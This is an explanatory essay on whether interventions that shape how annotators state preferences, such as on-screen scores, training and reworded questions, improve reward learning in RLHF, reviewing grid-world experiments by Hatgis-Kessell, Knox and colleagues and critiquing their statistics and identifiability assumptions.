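# Can methods for improving how people state preferences work in RLHF when the true reward is unknown?

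## What an elicitation intervention changes, and why testing one needs a known reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on a reward learned from human judgements of its behaviour. Developers use it when they cannot write down what they want as a formula but people can recognise it. It became widely known through chatbots such as ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2, which were all trained with some version of it.

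An algorithm that learns from the judgements of people, called annotators, needs an assumed rule for how what a person values leads to what they choose. If the rule is wrong, the learned reward can be wrong even when every annotator answers honestly. One remedy is to look for a better rule. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (first posted in January 2025, revised in April 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead keep the rule and change the answers, by showing annotators extra information, training them or rewording the question. Each of these is an elicitation intervention, a change meant to affect how people express their preferences but not what they value.

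The experimenters tested these interventions in small grid worlds, board-like games in which they set the reward themselves and could check the algorithm's results against it. That check is impossible for open-ended tasks such as writing a condolence letter with a chatbot, where no agreed procedure decides which of two outputs is better. Whether the interventions would help with such tasks is an open question, and much of the answer depends on what "true reward" means.

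### How RLHF turns comparisons into behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment gives the system a number, called a reward, after each action, and the system learns to maximise the total. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) popularised a version in which the reward comes from a person's judgements instead. The person watches two segments, which are short sequences of situations and actions, and picks the better one.

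Annotators compare many such pairs. Each comparison is stored as the two segments and a label for the preferred one. A tie counts as half a vote for each segment.

Developers then fit a reward model, a function that assigns a number to behaviour. They start from arbitrary settings, work out how probable the annotators' actual choices would be if those numbers were right, and adjust the numbers to make the choices more probable. The quantity they minimise is the cross-entropy loss. Leaving ties aside, it is

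loss = − Σ log P(chosen segment preferred to rejected segment | reward model)

where the sum runs over all the labelled pairs. A choice with a predicted probability of 0.98 adds 0.02 to the loss. A choice with a predicted probability of 0.12 adds 2.13, so confident mistakes dominate the fitting. Pure guessing costs 0.69 per label.

The last step is to train a policy, the rule by which the system picks its actions, to score well on the reward model. With a chatbot, the prompt is the situation and the whole reply counts as one action. The language model produces the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) describes a common arrangement in which the language model gets no reward until the final token, when it gets the reward model's score for the complete reply.

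This procedure gets information about the annotators' values only from their labels, and what a label implies about the reward depends on the formula for P.

### Three formulas for a choice

That formula is the preference model. The three preference models that matter here all give each segment a score S and put the difference between the scores through the logistic function:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[S(A) − S(B)]))

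Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, a lead of 2 gives 0.88 and a lead of 4 gives 0.98. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF for language models, Lambert traces the formula to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by the statisticians Bradley and Terry. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best behaviour unchanged but alters the predicted probabilities. A number above 1 moves them towards 0 or 1, and a number below 1 moves them towards 0.5. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and their co-authors therefore fit the scale to the data before they compare models.

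The models differ in S. The most common choice is the **partial return**, the sum of the rewards inside the segment:

S = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Everything before and after the segment drops out of account.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed **regret** as an alternative. It needs two more quantities. Let V(s) be the highest total reward anyone could expect to collect from situation s onwards, and let Q(s, a) be the same total for someone who must first take action a. Then

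regret = Σ [V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)], and S = −regret

A segment's regret is the total expected reward its decisions lose compared with the best decision available at each moment. A segment of optimal decisions has zero regret.

The **change in expected return** counts what the segment brought in and how far it improved or damaged the prospects:

S = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) + V(end) − V(start)

When every action has a certain outcome, change in expected return equals regret with the sign reversed, so the two models predict identical choices. Their predictions can differ when outcomes depend on chance. Knox and colleagues discuss a gamble like this one in their 2022 paper. A safe action scores 0, and a risky one gains 9 points or loses 10 with equal probability, for an average loss of half a point. If someone takes the risk and wins, regret still counts that average loss, so the regret model gives the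 safe segment a 0.62 probability of being preferred. Change in expected return counts the 9 points won, so that model gives the lucky gamble a probability above 0.999.

A made-up delivery game shows how far partial return and regret can diverge without luck. Each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1 point and vanishes when collected, and reaching the destination adds 50. The van starts six moves away, so the best possible total is 44. On path A, the van drives three moves towards the destination, while on path B it drives three moves in the wrong direction and collects two coins.

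| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward earned on the path | −3 | −1 |
| Most still obtainable afterwards | 47 | 41 |
| Sum of the two | 44 | 40 |
| Regret (44 minus the sum) | 0 | 4 |

B's partial return is higher by 2, so the model based on partial return predicts that an annotator will choose B with probability 0.88. A's regret is lower by 4, so the model based on regret predicts that the annotator will choose A with probability 0.98. The starting value of 44 cancels because both paths begin in the same place.

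Most people would presumably pick A. Suppose an annotator does, but the algorithm assumes that people choose by partial return. The label then has a loss of 2.13 under the real rewards, so training pushes the reward model to give A's three moves a higher total reward than B's. It might learn a penalty for coins or a bonus for driving towards the destination, neither of which is in the game's rules. The annotator's choice was sensible, and the error comes from assuming that it was based on partial return.

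### Change the model or change the answers

Knox and colleagues responded to this mismatch in 2022 by changing the model. They taught people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk a delivery game much like the one above, with rewards in dollars, and collected 1,812 usable preferences from 50 of them. They then put the rewards they had taught into each preference model and measured how well it predicted those preferences. Guessing gives an average loss of 0.69, which the partial return model reduced to 0.62 and the regret model to 0.57.

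Those losses mean that the partial return model typically gave a probability of about 0.54 to the choice people made, and the regret model about 0.57. The regret model fits better, but it still doesn't describe the annotators closely. Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because even a correct model gives probabilities near one half when two segments have nearly equal scores. The researchers also deliberately designed the game so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to work out the best route. This puts the regret model at a disadvantage, because it assumes that people can recognize good decisions.

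The other response also began with this 2023 paper. It conjectured that people can judge either the quality of a decision or the desirability of its outcome, and that training or interface design could influence which one they judge. It closed with a call for research on "influencing people to conform to a desired preference model", which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, a group that included some of the same researchers, took up.

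They give two reasons for trying to change how people answer. Any descriptive model of human choice will be imperfect, because people differ and are subject to influences that are hard to model. Even a perfect model might be awkward to use for learning. Developers may prefer a target model, the preference model they want annotators to follow, because it permits a simpler algorithm, needs fewer labels or comes with a mathematical guarantee.

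The second reason is more interesting because it would still hold even if we fully understood human preferences. It also relies more on the intervention leaving people's values unchanged. Developers who fit the wrong model to people can reinterpret the same labels later. But if they train people to answer by a rule, the labels reflect both the rule and the person's own preferences, and no later analysis can fully separate the two.

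### Three things people mean by the true reward

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people use their reward function to produce preferences, without changing the function itself. Testing whether an intervention does this requires knowing the function. "True reward" can mean three different things.

The *assigned reward* is the one an experimenter writes down. In the delivery game, it is minus 1 for plain road, minus 50 for hitting a sheep, and plus 50 for arriving. The experimenter teaches it to the annotators, hides it from the learning algorithm, and uses it at the end to score the policy.

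The *held reward* is whatever the annotator actually values. RLHF theory assumes that each person has such a reward function and that their choices are noisy evidence of it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person whose preferences satisfy a few axioms behaves as if maximising a single numerical utility, but Lambert thinks essentially none of those axioms hold for RLHF annotators. Their preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, can be circular and reduce many considerations to one number. In the strongest version of this worry, people partly construct their preferences when asked.

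The *ideal reward* is the one the designers ought to want. It may differ from what the annotators like and from what the designers wrote in their instructions.

In a grid world, the assigned reward stands in for all three. The designers want the van to follow the rules they made up for it. The annotators have just learned those rules and have little reason to bring other values to a cartoon van. Someone might object to running over a sheep under any circumstances, but the penalty for doing so is 50, so that objection rarely changes which behavior they prefer. Knox and colleagues reduced much of the remaining mismatch by removing people who scored poorly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. In one of the later experiments, equivalent filters removed 33 of 60 participants. The assigned reward therefore matches the annotators' own partly because of how the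 experiment was designed, and the match holds for the people who remain after screening.

In an example from Lambert's lecture, two language models each write a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and nobody has assigned a reward to either poem. One annotator may like rhyme while another finds it childish, and either may answer differently at another time. It is a separate question whether the designers should want, for example, poems that please the person who asked or poems that are good. Lambert points out that developers normally give annotators detailed instructions, and that OpenAI's included pages of guidance on ranking helpful, truthful and harmless answers. He says it is unsettled whether annotators follow such instructions or their own values, and whether the judgements of people at work carry over to the people who will use the product.

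Suppose a developer changes the question from "Which poem do you prefer?" to "Which poem shows better craft?" and the labels shift. The new wording may have helped annotators express the taste they already had, or it may have led them to set that taste aside and apply the standard in the question. Both could produce the same labels. In the delivery game, the developer could compare the labels with the assigned reward to see whether the change had helped, but the goldfish example has no assigned reward.

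In 2017, Christiano and colleagues wrote that if a reward function generated the preferences, the agent ought to earn a high total reward according to that function, which an experimenter can measure. Otherwise, they wrote, "all we can do is qualitatively evaluate" how well the agent satisfies the person's preferences.

### Better-fitting labels and better rewards

Anyone who recommends an elicitation intervention is making two claims. The first is that it improves conformance, meaning the target model predicts the annotators' labels better than before. The second is that the reward learned from those labels is better, meaning a policy trained on it behaves better. The second claim is the one that matters in practice. Knox and colleagues treated their 2022 prediction scores as only a means to well-aligned rewards and policies.

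Measuring conformance also requires a known reward, even though conformance concerns only labels. The researchers could compute the losses of 0.62 and 0.57 because they knew which rewards to put into the formulas. Without known rewards, a developer would have to fit a reward and a preference model together, and an error in one can hide an error in the other. In the delivery example, if path A's moves are assigned a total reward of 0 and path B's a total of −4, the partial-return formula predicts a preference for A with probability 0.98, the same as the regret formula did with the original rewards, so an annotator who ignores partial return can appear to follow it closely.

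A poor fit does not always lead to a poor result, either. In the 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues studied what happens when people choose by regret but the algorithm assumes they choose by partial return. The algorithm learns roughly how much worse each action is than the best one available (the "optimal advantage") and treats that as the reward. If it learned this quantity exactly, the best policies would be the same as under the real reward. Errors from finite data can arbitrarily bias the policy toward finishing the task early or never finishing it, though Knox and colleagues found the damage tolerable on average.

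A preference model can also predict labels tolerably well and still produce bad policies. The partial return model predicted the 1,812 labels better than guessing. But when the researchers left out a batch of comparisons they had collected specially to help it, the policies it produced did worse than moving at random. Lambert makes a similar complaint about language models, where developers often judge a reward model by how accurately it predicts preferences. He calls that accuracy "a proxy for a proxy".

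In these interventions too, labels that fit the target model better did not always produce a better reward. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to judge by partial return, the labels moved clearly towards the target model (p < 0.01), but the reward learned from them led to good behaviour less often than the untrained group's did. They attribute this to a weakness in what partial-return labels can reveal about a reward. Those participants also said they agreed with the rule less often, averaging 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 6.3 among people trained on regret. In another experiment, people learned to judge by regret in one game and then labelled behaviour in a different one. Their labels fitted the regret model no better than the control group's, but the learned reward was better. Each group had ten people and the researchers judged reward quality by inspecting performance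 curves, so neither result is firm on its own. The researchers could see both results only because they had a known reward to check against.

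## Experiments in grid worlds where the reward is known

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues published five experiments in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. The first three each tested one intervention: showing annotators a score for each segment, training them to judge by a rule, and rewording the question. The fourth repeated the training but used a different game for labelling, and the fifth repeated the rewording in a game that involves chance. In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to an intervention group or a control group.

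### The game, the annotators and the measures

The annotators judged paths in the delivery game, where a van moves one square at a time and loses 1 point for each move on plain road or 2 on brick. A square may also hold a roadblock, which subtracts another point, or a coin, which adds one. Coins stay in place after the van passes, and at best a coin cancels the point lost by moving. If the van drives into a house or off the edge, it stays put and still loses the points for the surface it is on. The game ends when the van reaches the destination, which adds 50 points, or a sheep, which subtracts 50.

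People learned these rules by driving the van on practice maps. They then saw pairs of short segments, most three moves long, and said which one they preferred. The researchers discarded all "can't tell" answers.

For the first experiment, they recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid them $5. For the other experiments, they used Prolific, another online recruitment service, and paid $7.50 for a session with training and $3.75 for a session in the rewording experiment, which took about half as long.

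The researchers screened people with a comprehension survey and then with the sheep test, much as Knox and colleagues had done. One survey question was whether entering the brick area is ever a good choice, which it sometimes is. They set the survey's cut-off by looking at a histogram of the scores. Both preference models predict that people will avoid the sheep, so the sheep test probably raises measured accuracy a little in every group.

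The experiments measured conformance to the target model in two ways. One was the model's cross-entropy loss, computed with the assigned rewards. The other was the accuracy of a noiseless version of the model, which drops the logistic curve and always predicts that people choose the segment with the better score. Annotators' labels can include ties, so 50% accuracy is only a rough benchmark for guessing.

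| Intervention | Target model | Accuracy, control group | Accuracy, intervention group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the screen | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Score on the screen | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training, same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
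| Reworded question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Reworded question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Reworded question, game with chance | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Reworded question, game with chance | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

In each of the four experiments that tested both regret and partial return, the control group's labels fitted regret better. Interventions towards partial return therefore had more room to improve the fit, and the largest gains in the table are for partial return, except where the score was shown on screen.

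### Putting the score on the screen

One group saw each segment's partial return, labelled "score", along with the costs and coins that made it up. Another group saw the best score possible from the starting point, the best score still possible after the moves shown, and the difference between the two, which is the regret but was labelled "opportunity cost". The control group saw only the two paths. All three groups answered the question "Which shows better behavior?", and nobody told them to use the numbers.

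The labels moved towards the displayed score by 27 percentage points for partial return and 20 for regret. The researchers report p below 0.001 for both, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the intervention had no effect. They present the experiment as a proof of concept, since a developer who could calculate these scores would already have the reward and would not need annotators. The experiment shows that people's labels are easy to move. But about a quarter of the labels still failed to match the target model even when the relevant score was displayed, which suggests a limit to how far they can be moved. Some of those labels may be for pairs with equal scores, where a person has to choose on other grounds or declare a tie.

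The groups labeled different mixes of pairs, which complicates the comparison. The researchers collected labels in two stages. In the first, every segment lasted three moves. In the second, one segment in each pair ended early, which usually makes the choice easier because the ending gains or loses 50 points. These early-ending pairs made up 46% of the partial return group's pairs and 41% of the regret group's, but only 21% of the control group's.

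If the published accuracies pool both stages, as the data for learning rewards did, we can calculate the most this could matter. In the extreme case, all of the control group's labels on early-ending pairs would match the target model. With the same mix of pairs as the intervention groups, the control group would then have scored 65% instead of 48.6% for partial return, and 67% instead of 55.9% for regret. Both figures are still well below 75%, so the display almost certainly had an effect, but the published gains could be more than double the real ones.

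This was by far the largest experiment, with 124 people in the first stage and 55 in the second. The researchers lost the data they had filtered out, so nobody knows how many people they excluded.

### Training people to judge by a rule

For the second experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept ten people in each group. The partial return group learned to calculate a path's "score so far". They calculated it for three segments, with corrections, and then practised on 18 pairs. They did the first six without guidance and the next six after a worked example, with feedback on each answer. Before the last six, they read a warning not to choose a path because it looked likely to score well later.

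The regret group followed the same course with a different quantity, the "biggest possible final score", which is what the path has earned plus the most the van could still earn. Because both paths start from the same square, the higher total means the lower regret. They were instructed not to choose a path merely because it had the higher score so far.

Each group then labelled the same 500 pairs, with 50 pairs per person and no further feedback. Compared with the control group, accuracy rose by 22 points for partial return and by less than 7 points for regret, which had a much higher starting point.

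Each of the three groups answered a different question at this stage. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return group answered "which path has the highest score so far?", and the regret group answered which path had the highest "biggest possible final score". The last two questions have correct answers that can be calculated, so someone could answer them correctly without preferring the path they picked. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the training from the effect of the question. It also does not show whether trained people would keep using the rule if asked only which path they preferred, which would be more useful to know about training.

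The researchers consider another objection, that the interventions merely taught people the game's rewards more thoroughly. They reply that a group that understood the rewards better should produce labels with the lowest loss under both preference models, and no group did. This is a good answer for partial return training, which made labels fit partial return better and regret worse. It is less convincing for regret training, because the regret group's labels had a lower loss than the control group's under both models, as one would expect if the training had partly worked by teaching the game.

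The researchers excluded 19 of the 49 participants: 9 of 19 in the control group, 9 of 19 in the partial return group and only 1 of 11 in the regret group. Regret training may have helped people pass the comprehension survey. Whatever the cause, the remaining groups were no longer comparable in the way that random assignment is meant to ensure. Only the roughly half of the control group who had understood the game remained, compared with nearly everyone in the regret group. This probably made regret training look less effective, because it was compared with a more select control group, but nobody can be sure how the excluded people would have labelled.

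The statistical evidence for regret is also weaker than reported. The researchers give p = 0.0025 for the rise in accuracy from 68.8% to 75.4%. Recalculating the same test from those percentages and the published label counts (473 in the control group and 491 in the regret group) gives about 0.025. Their separate test on the loss, which compares the groups pair by pair, does give p < 0.01.

The partial return group agreed with its rule much less often than the regret group did (4.2 against 6.3 out of 7), although both groups found the explanations helpful (5.8 and 6.4). So people trained on partial return understood the rule and mostly applied it, but agreed with it only about half the time. When someone applies a rule they disagree with, their label mostly reflects the rule and is poor evidence of what they would have chosen themselves.

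#### Labelling a different game

Developers would normally have to train annotators on one task and use them on another. To imitate this, the researchers gave new groups of ten people the same training on the delivery game, then had them label a different game in which a spaceship travels to Earth. The player gains 50 points for reaching Earth and loses 100 for the bad ending. Each ordinary move loses 5 points, and each move through an asteroid field loses 15. The player also gains 3 points for each gold nugget and loses 1 for each piece of space junk. All the annotators learned these rewards before labelling.

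Training on the partial return rule carried over, with accuracy of 86.3% in the trained group and 60.0% in the control group. Training on regret did not improve accuracy, which was 72.6% in the trained group and 72.9% in the control group.

The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game wore people out, and their survey gives this some support. People trained on regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 out of 7, compared with 1.2 for people trained on partial return. They rated their ability to work out the quantity they were taught at 4.6, compared with 6.0, but they agreed with their rule more, at 6.6 compared with 4.8. All three differences were significant at the 0.05 level, whereas the ratings for focus and ability had not differed significantly in the original training experiment. But 2.4 is still near the "very easy" end of the scale, and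 these figures don't compare either trained group with the control group, so fatigue is plausible but not shown to be the cause.

A simpler explanation, which the researchers also mention, is that training had little room to improve the fit with regret. Training raised the fit to 75.4% in the delivery game, but the untrained group in the space game was already at 72.9%. Reaching 75.4% there would have been a gain of only two or three points, far too small for an experiment of this size to detect. The researchers suggest teaching people to estimate regret by intuition, since untrained people seem to do something like that already, but have not tried it.

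For the successful half of this experiment, the researchers' summary table marks the accuracy gain for partial return as significant at the 0.01 level, but their appendix gives p = 0.049. Neither number fits the data well, because a rise of 26 points with close to 500 labels in each group should give a p-value far below both. The gain is large enough that the error, wherever it lies, hardly matters.

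### Rewording the question

Training takes time, and people may struggle to apply an idea like partial return to a chatbot's answers. In the third experiment, the researchers therefore changed only the question. The control group again answered "Which path do you prefer?" The question meant to encourage partial return was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the one meant to encourage regret was "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The researchers chose these wordings by voting among themselves. They rejected alternatives such as asking which path an expert would be more likely to take, or which would be better if the task ended there.

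Asking about immediate outcomes raised the fit with partial return from 54.8% to 65.2% (p = 0.016), less than half the gain from training. In the researchers' plots, people asked about immediate outcomes still favoured paths that left the van well placed for later, which may explain why the gain was so modest.

Asking about decision-making did not help. Accuracy under the regret model fell slightly, from 69.9% to 68.7%, and the loss improved by an amount that could easily be chance (p = 0.685). In their summary table, the researchers mark both results as non-significant trends in the hoped-for direction, although accuracy moved the other way. In their appendix, they state more accurately that regret did not predict these labels any better than the control group's.

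The exclusions were heavier here but more evenly spread across the groups. The researchers removed 11 of 20 people from the control group, 9 of 18 from the partial return group and 13 of 22 from the regret group, which left nine in each. They had planned on ten but could not find a tenth person for the regret group who passed the comprehension test, and they feared that the pool of available people had changed in the meantime. The results therefore come from the minority of recruits who understood a simple game well, which is a limitation for a method whose appeal is that it needs no training.

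#### Adding chance to the game

Regret and change in expected return can predict different choices only when outcomes depend on chance, so for the last experiment Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels to the delivery game. A van that enters a tunnel comes out of another one, picked at random, at no extra cost. Entering a tunnel is worth the risk only when the van is far from its destination.

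For regret, they kept the question about decision-making. For change in expected return, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping people would consider both what the path had earned and where it left the van. Each group had ten people.

Neither question had a significant effect on its target model. The p-values for the loss were 0.412 for regret and 0.876 for change in expected return. Under the noiseless models, accuracy rose by less than 2 points for change in expected return and fell by almost 5 points for regret.

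One effect was significant, and the researchers had not intended it. Asking people which path they would prefer to start with made their labels fit the regret model better than the control group's did (p < 0.05 in the main text, p < 0.01 in an appendix). This is weak evidence for the researchers' claim that wording can influence people significantly. Two questions and two models give four comparisons, and if these were independent, the chance of at least one falling below 0.05 by luck would be close to one in five. If the stricter figure is right, luck is a less likely explanation, but the finding would then be that a question designed to produce one kind of judgement produced another.

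### Ten people and five hundred labels

Except in the first experiment, every comparison involves nine or ten people per group, each of whom gave about 50 labels. The researchers ran their statistical tests as though 500 labels came from 500 people. But labels from the same person tend to be similar, because someone who dislikes roadblocks or has misunderstood the tunnels will show it repeatedly. Two or three such people can shift the average of a small group.

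A standard correction divides the number of labels by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of labels per person and ρ is the correlation between labels from the same person. The researchers do not report ρ. If ρ were 0.1, the divisor would be 5.9, and 500 labels would carry about as much information as 85 independent ones.

On that assumption, the gain from partial return training would still be about three times its standard error in the delivery game and nearly four times in the space game. A gain usually has to be at least twice its standard error to count as significant. The gain from regret training would be about equal to its standard error, and the gain from asking about immediate outcomes would be 1.3 times its standard error, so neither would be significant. These figures depend on a guess about ρ, but the researchers have released their data, so anyone could avoid the guess by running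 a test that treats each person as one unit.

The choice of sample size had the same weakness. The researchers settled on 500 pairs by checking how many labels it took to tell the groups apart in the first experiment, which had a strong intervention and many annotators. They could use that calculation to estimate how many labels to collect, but not how many people to collect them from.

Apart from the effect of the on-screen score, the best-supported finding about labels is that people can learn to judge by partial return and apply that rule to a second game. This is also the rule they were less inclined to follow on their own and agreed with less after learning it.

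### Whether the learned rewards improved

The researchers then learned a reward from each group's labels, using the target model as the assumed preference model, and worked out the best policy for that reward. They scored the policy on the assigned reward:

score = (policy's return − random policy's return) / (best possible return − random policy's return)

A policy that moves at random scores 0, a perfect one scores 1, and anything above 0.9 counted as near-optimal. To see how the results varied with the amount of data, the researchers split each group's labels into equal parts, learned a reward from each part, and recorded how often the resulting policy was near-optimal. They repeated this with ten random splits and compared the resulting curves by eye. Repeating the splits evens out chance differences in how the labels are divided, but not in who the annotators were, because every split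 reuses the same people's labels.

Most of the comparisons favoured the interventions:

- With the score on the screen, the labels led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the control group's for both target models. The one exception was a tie for partial return at the largest amount of data.
- Regret training did better than no training.
- In the space game, both kinds of training did better than none.
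- Both reworded questions did better than the neutral one in the ordinary delivery game.
- In the game with tunnels, the question meant to encourage change in expected return did better than the neutral one. The question about decision-making did better with more data and no better, or worse, with less.

The clear failure, already mentioned, was partial return training in the delivery game.

The researchers' explanation starts with the fact that, when two segments are the same length, labels based on partial return can't show whether a constant has been added to the reward for every move. Suppose that two segments each last three moves and every move really loses 1 point. Adding 2 points to the reward for every move raises both totals by 6. The difference between them stays the same, so the partial return model makes the same predictions. But the best behaviour changes, because the van should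 head for its destination if each move loses 1 point and drive around for ever if each move earns 1 point.

A pair in which one segment ends early can distinguish between rewards that differ only by a constant per move. If one path reaches the destination in one move and the other lasts three, adding 2 points per move raises the first total by 2 and the second by 6, which changes the difference between them and therefore the predicted preference. The researchers deliberately chose many such pairs for the first experiment. For the training and rewording experiments, they mostly generated segments from random moves, to be more realistic, and only 72 of the 500 pairs had a segment that ended early.

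To test the explanation, they added 50 artificial pairs to each group's data. In each pair, one segment reached the destination early and the other did not finish. The partial return model labelled these pairs using the assigned rewards, without human input. Learning with partial return then led to near-optimal behaviour more often for every group and every amount of data. Learning with regret, which does not have this gap, gave much the same results as before.

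This supports the explanation, though the researchers claim only that the missing pairs account for the failure "at least in part". The added labels were correct by construction and made up about a tenth of the data, so they could have led to some improvement on any kind of pair. A comparison with 50 equally correct labels on ordinary three-move pairs would have shown whether the early endings made the difference, although the lack of change under the regret model suggests that they did.

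The other weakness is that both groups labelled the same pairs, so a shortage of early endings explains why learning with partial return went badly in general but not why it went worse after training. Knox and colleagues found that labels based on regret can still yield good policies when the algorithm assumes partial return, which may explain the difference. The researchers suggest this finding as the reason the regret-trained group's labels gave good results under that assumption. The same reasoning would apply to the control group, whose labels also leaned towards regret. If so, training people to match the algorithm's assumption removed an accidental advantage of the mismatch. The researchers leave this for future work.

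They write in their conclusion that "All training-based interventions resulted in learning more aligned reward functions", but only three of the four training comparisons improved the learned reward. The exception was partial return training, which has a cross in their summary table and a note on the missing pairs.

The larger difficulty is that better labels and better rewards were only weakly associated. Across the ten comparisons in the table above, the loss under the target model improved significantly in six and the learned reward improved in eight. Both happened in five, close to the 4.8 expected if the two were unrelated. With only ten noisy comparisons from a few small groups, a real link could easily go undetected, so these results cannot show that conformance is irrelevant. But these interventions are supposed to improve the reward by making people's answers fit the target model,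 and in three comparisons the reward improved without a significant improvement in fit. In those three, either the intervention helped in some way that the researchers did not measure, or the reward improved by chance.

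## What the known reward did in those experiments, and why labels alone cannot replace it

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the assigned reward for seven purposes. A developer working on an open-ended task would have to serve each purpose another way or do without it.

| Job | How the researchers used the assigned reward | What a developer could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching the task | Taught people what each move and object was worth | Written guidelines and examples |
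| Displaying scores | Showed each segment's partial return or regret | Nothing obvious |
| Marking practice answers | Told trainees which path was better, and why | Practice on a toy task with a known reward |
| Screening annotators | Excluded people who misunderstood the rules or preferred hitting the sheep | Attention checks and pairs with one plainly bad option |
| Selecting pairs | Included some pairs on which the preference models disagree | Random pairs, or pairs chosen for visible features |
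| Measuring conformance | Put the assigned rewards into each preference model | Nothing obvious |
| Scoring the learned reward | Measured how many points the resulting policy earned | People's verdicts on the results, or a substitute such as a hidden correct answer |

Some of these replacements are easy. People who judge letters or poems already have values, so nobody has to teach them a table of points. Asking annotators to choose between a sensible reply and gibberish would catch inattentive ones, much as the sheep test did. The comprehension survey is harder to replace because its correct answers come from the game's rules. Someone who rejects a guideline about rhyme may have misunderstood it or have different tastes, and excluding that person could remove some of the values the developer wanted to learn.

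People can practice on a toy task, but doing well in practice may be a poor predictor of how they label later. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues checked whether people who followed the regret rule more often in their last six practice pairs also followed it more often in the 50 pairs that counted. The correlation was −0.14 (p = 0.71), but with ten people this estimate is too imprecise to draw much from. They could not calculate a correlation for the partial return group because everyone in it had the same practice score.

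A developer could try replacing the on-screen scores with the current reward model's estimates. But if annotators deferred to those estimates, their labels would repeat the reward model's mistakes. Choosing pairs on which regret and partial return disagree also requires some idea of what the moves are worth. Pairs in which one segment ends early are easier to find, because anyone can see where a game ends.

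A developer without a known reward could not have labelled the 50 artificial pairs that helped explain why partial return training failed, and might never have noticed the failure.

The researchers taught people the rewards in all five experiments to make their analysis possible, so nobody judged by their own values. People who have just learned a table of points can add the points up, and they have little reason to change their minds about what a coin is worth. Someone judging a condolence letter has no such table, and training might change what they value as well as how they express it.

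### Two annotators who give the same labels

Without the assigned reward, the most serious gap is in measuring conformance to a preference model. Because of how the partial return and regret models are defined, a developer cannot tell which one people followed by fitting a reward to the labels under each and comparing the fits.

Under the regret model, a segment's score is the sum of the optimal advantages of its moves, where Adv(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s):

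S = Adv(s₁, a₁) + Adv(s₂, a₂) + … + Adv(sₙ, aₙ)

Partial return is also a sum of one number for each move in the segment. Both models put the difference between the two segments' sums through the same logistic function. Any set of labels is therefore exactly as probable from someone who judges by regret under a reward r as from someone who judges by partial return and whose reward is the optimal advantage under r.

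In the made-up delivery game, the two sets of numbers look like this:

| Move | Reward in the game | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the destination | −1 | 0 |
| Away from it, collecting a coin | 0 | −1 |
| Away from it, no coin | −1 | −2 |
| Last move, reaching the destination | +49 | 0 |

A move away from the destination loses an extra point on top of its own reward, because it leaves the van one move further away.

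Suppose one annotator accepts the game's rewards and judges by regret, while another doesn't care about arriving and only dislikes seeing the van go the wrong way, a little less if it picks up a coin. The right-hand column gives the second annotator's values, which they add up to judge a path. Both annotators score three moves towards the destination at 0 and three moves away with two coins at −4. Each therefore has a 0.98 probability of preferring the direct path, and their probabilities would also match on every other pair. Neither collecting more labels nor testing each model on labels held back from the fitting would distinguish the two annotators.

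The reverse does not hold in general, because an optimal advantage function has a maximum of zero in every situation and most rewards do not. For example, every move in one place might cross brick and lose 2 points, while every move in another uses plain road and loses 1. Someone who judges single moves by partial return will prefer the plain-road move with probability 0.73. Under the regret model, the best move in each place has zero regret whatever the reward, so an annotator comparing those two moves must be indifferent, and no reward can make the model reproduce the partial-return labels.

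Partial return is therefore the more flexible of the two models. If the developer puts no limits on the reward, then for any reward that makes regret fit a set of labels, some other reward makes partial return fit them equally well. Even people who followed regret perfectly would appear to follow partial return perfectly. Labels could in principle be evidence against regret, but they could not be evidence for regret over partial return. When both options are single actions from the same starting point, as with two replies to one prompt, labels cannot be evidence against regret either.

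Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the reward, so partial return could not match regret by using the optimal advantages as rewards.

### When the confusion is harmless

A developer who only wants good behaviour may not mind which rule people followed, because mistaking exact optimal advantages for rewards leaves the best policies unchanged. Knox and colleagues proved this in their 2023 paper. When optimal advantages are used as rewards, no action earns more than zero, and in every situation at least one action earns exactly zero. The highest possible total is therefore zero, and a policy reaches it only by always taking zero-scoring actions, which are the actions that were best under the real reward. This holds however heavily the algorithm discounts future rewards.

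The mistake can even speed up training. Knox and colleagues simulated 100 tasks and found that a standard algorithm, Q-learning, learned faster from estimated optimal advantages than from the real reward. A move's advantage already measures how good the move is, so the algorithm doesn't have to wait for the consequences.

The undetermined constant for each move again causes problems when the reward is estimated from a limited number of labels. If the constant is too high, a loop that returns to its starting point may have a positive total reward, and a policy can collect reward forever by repeating it. If every loop has a negative total, the policy will end the game even when continuing would be better.

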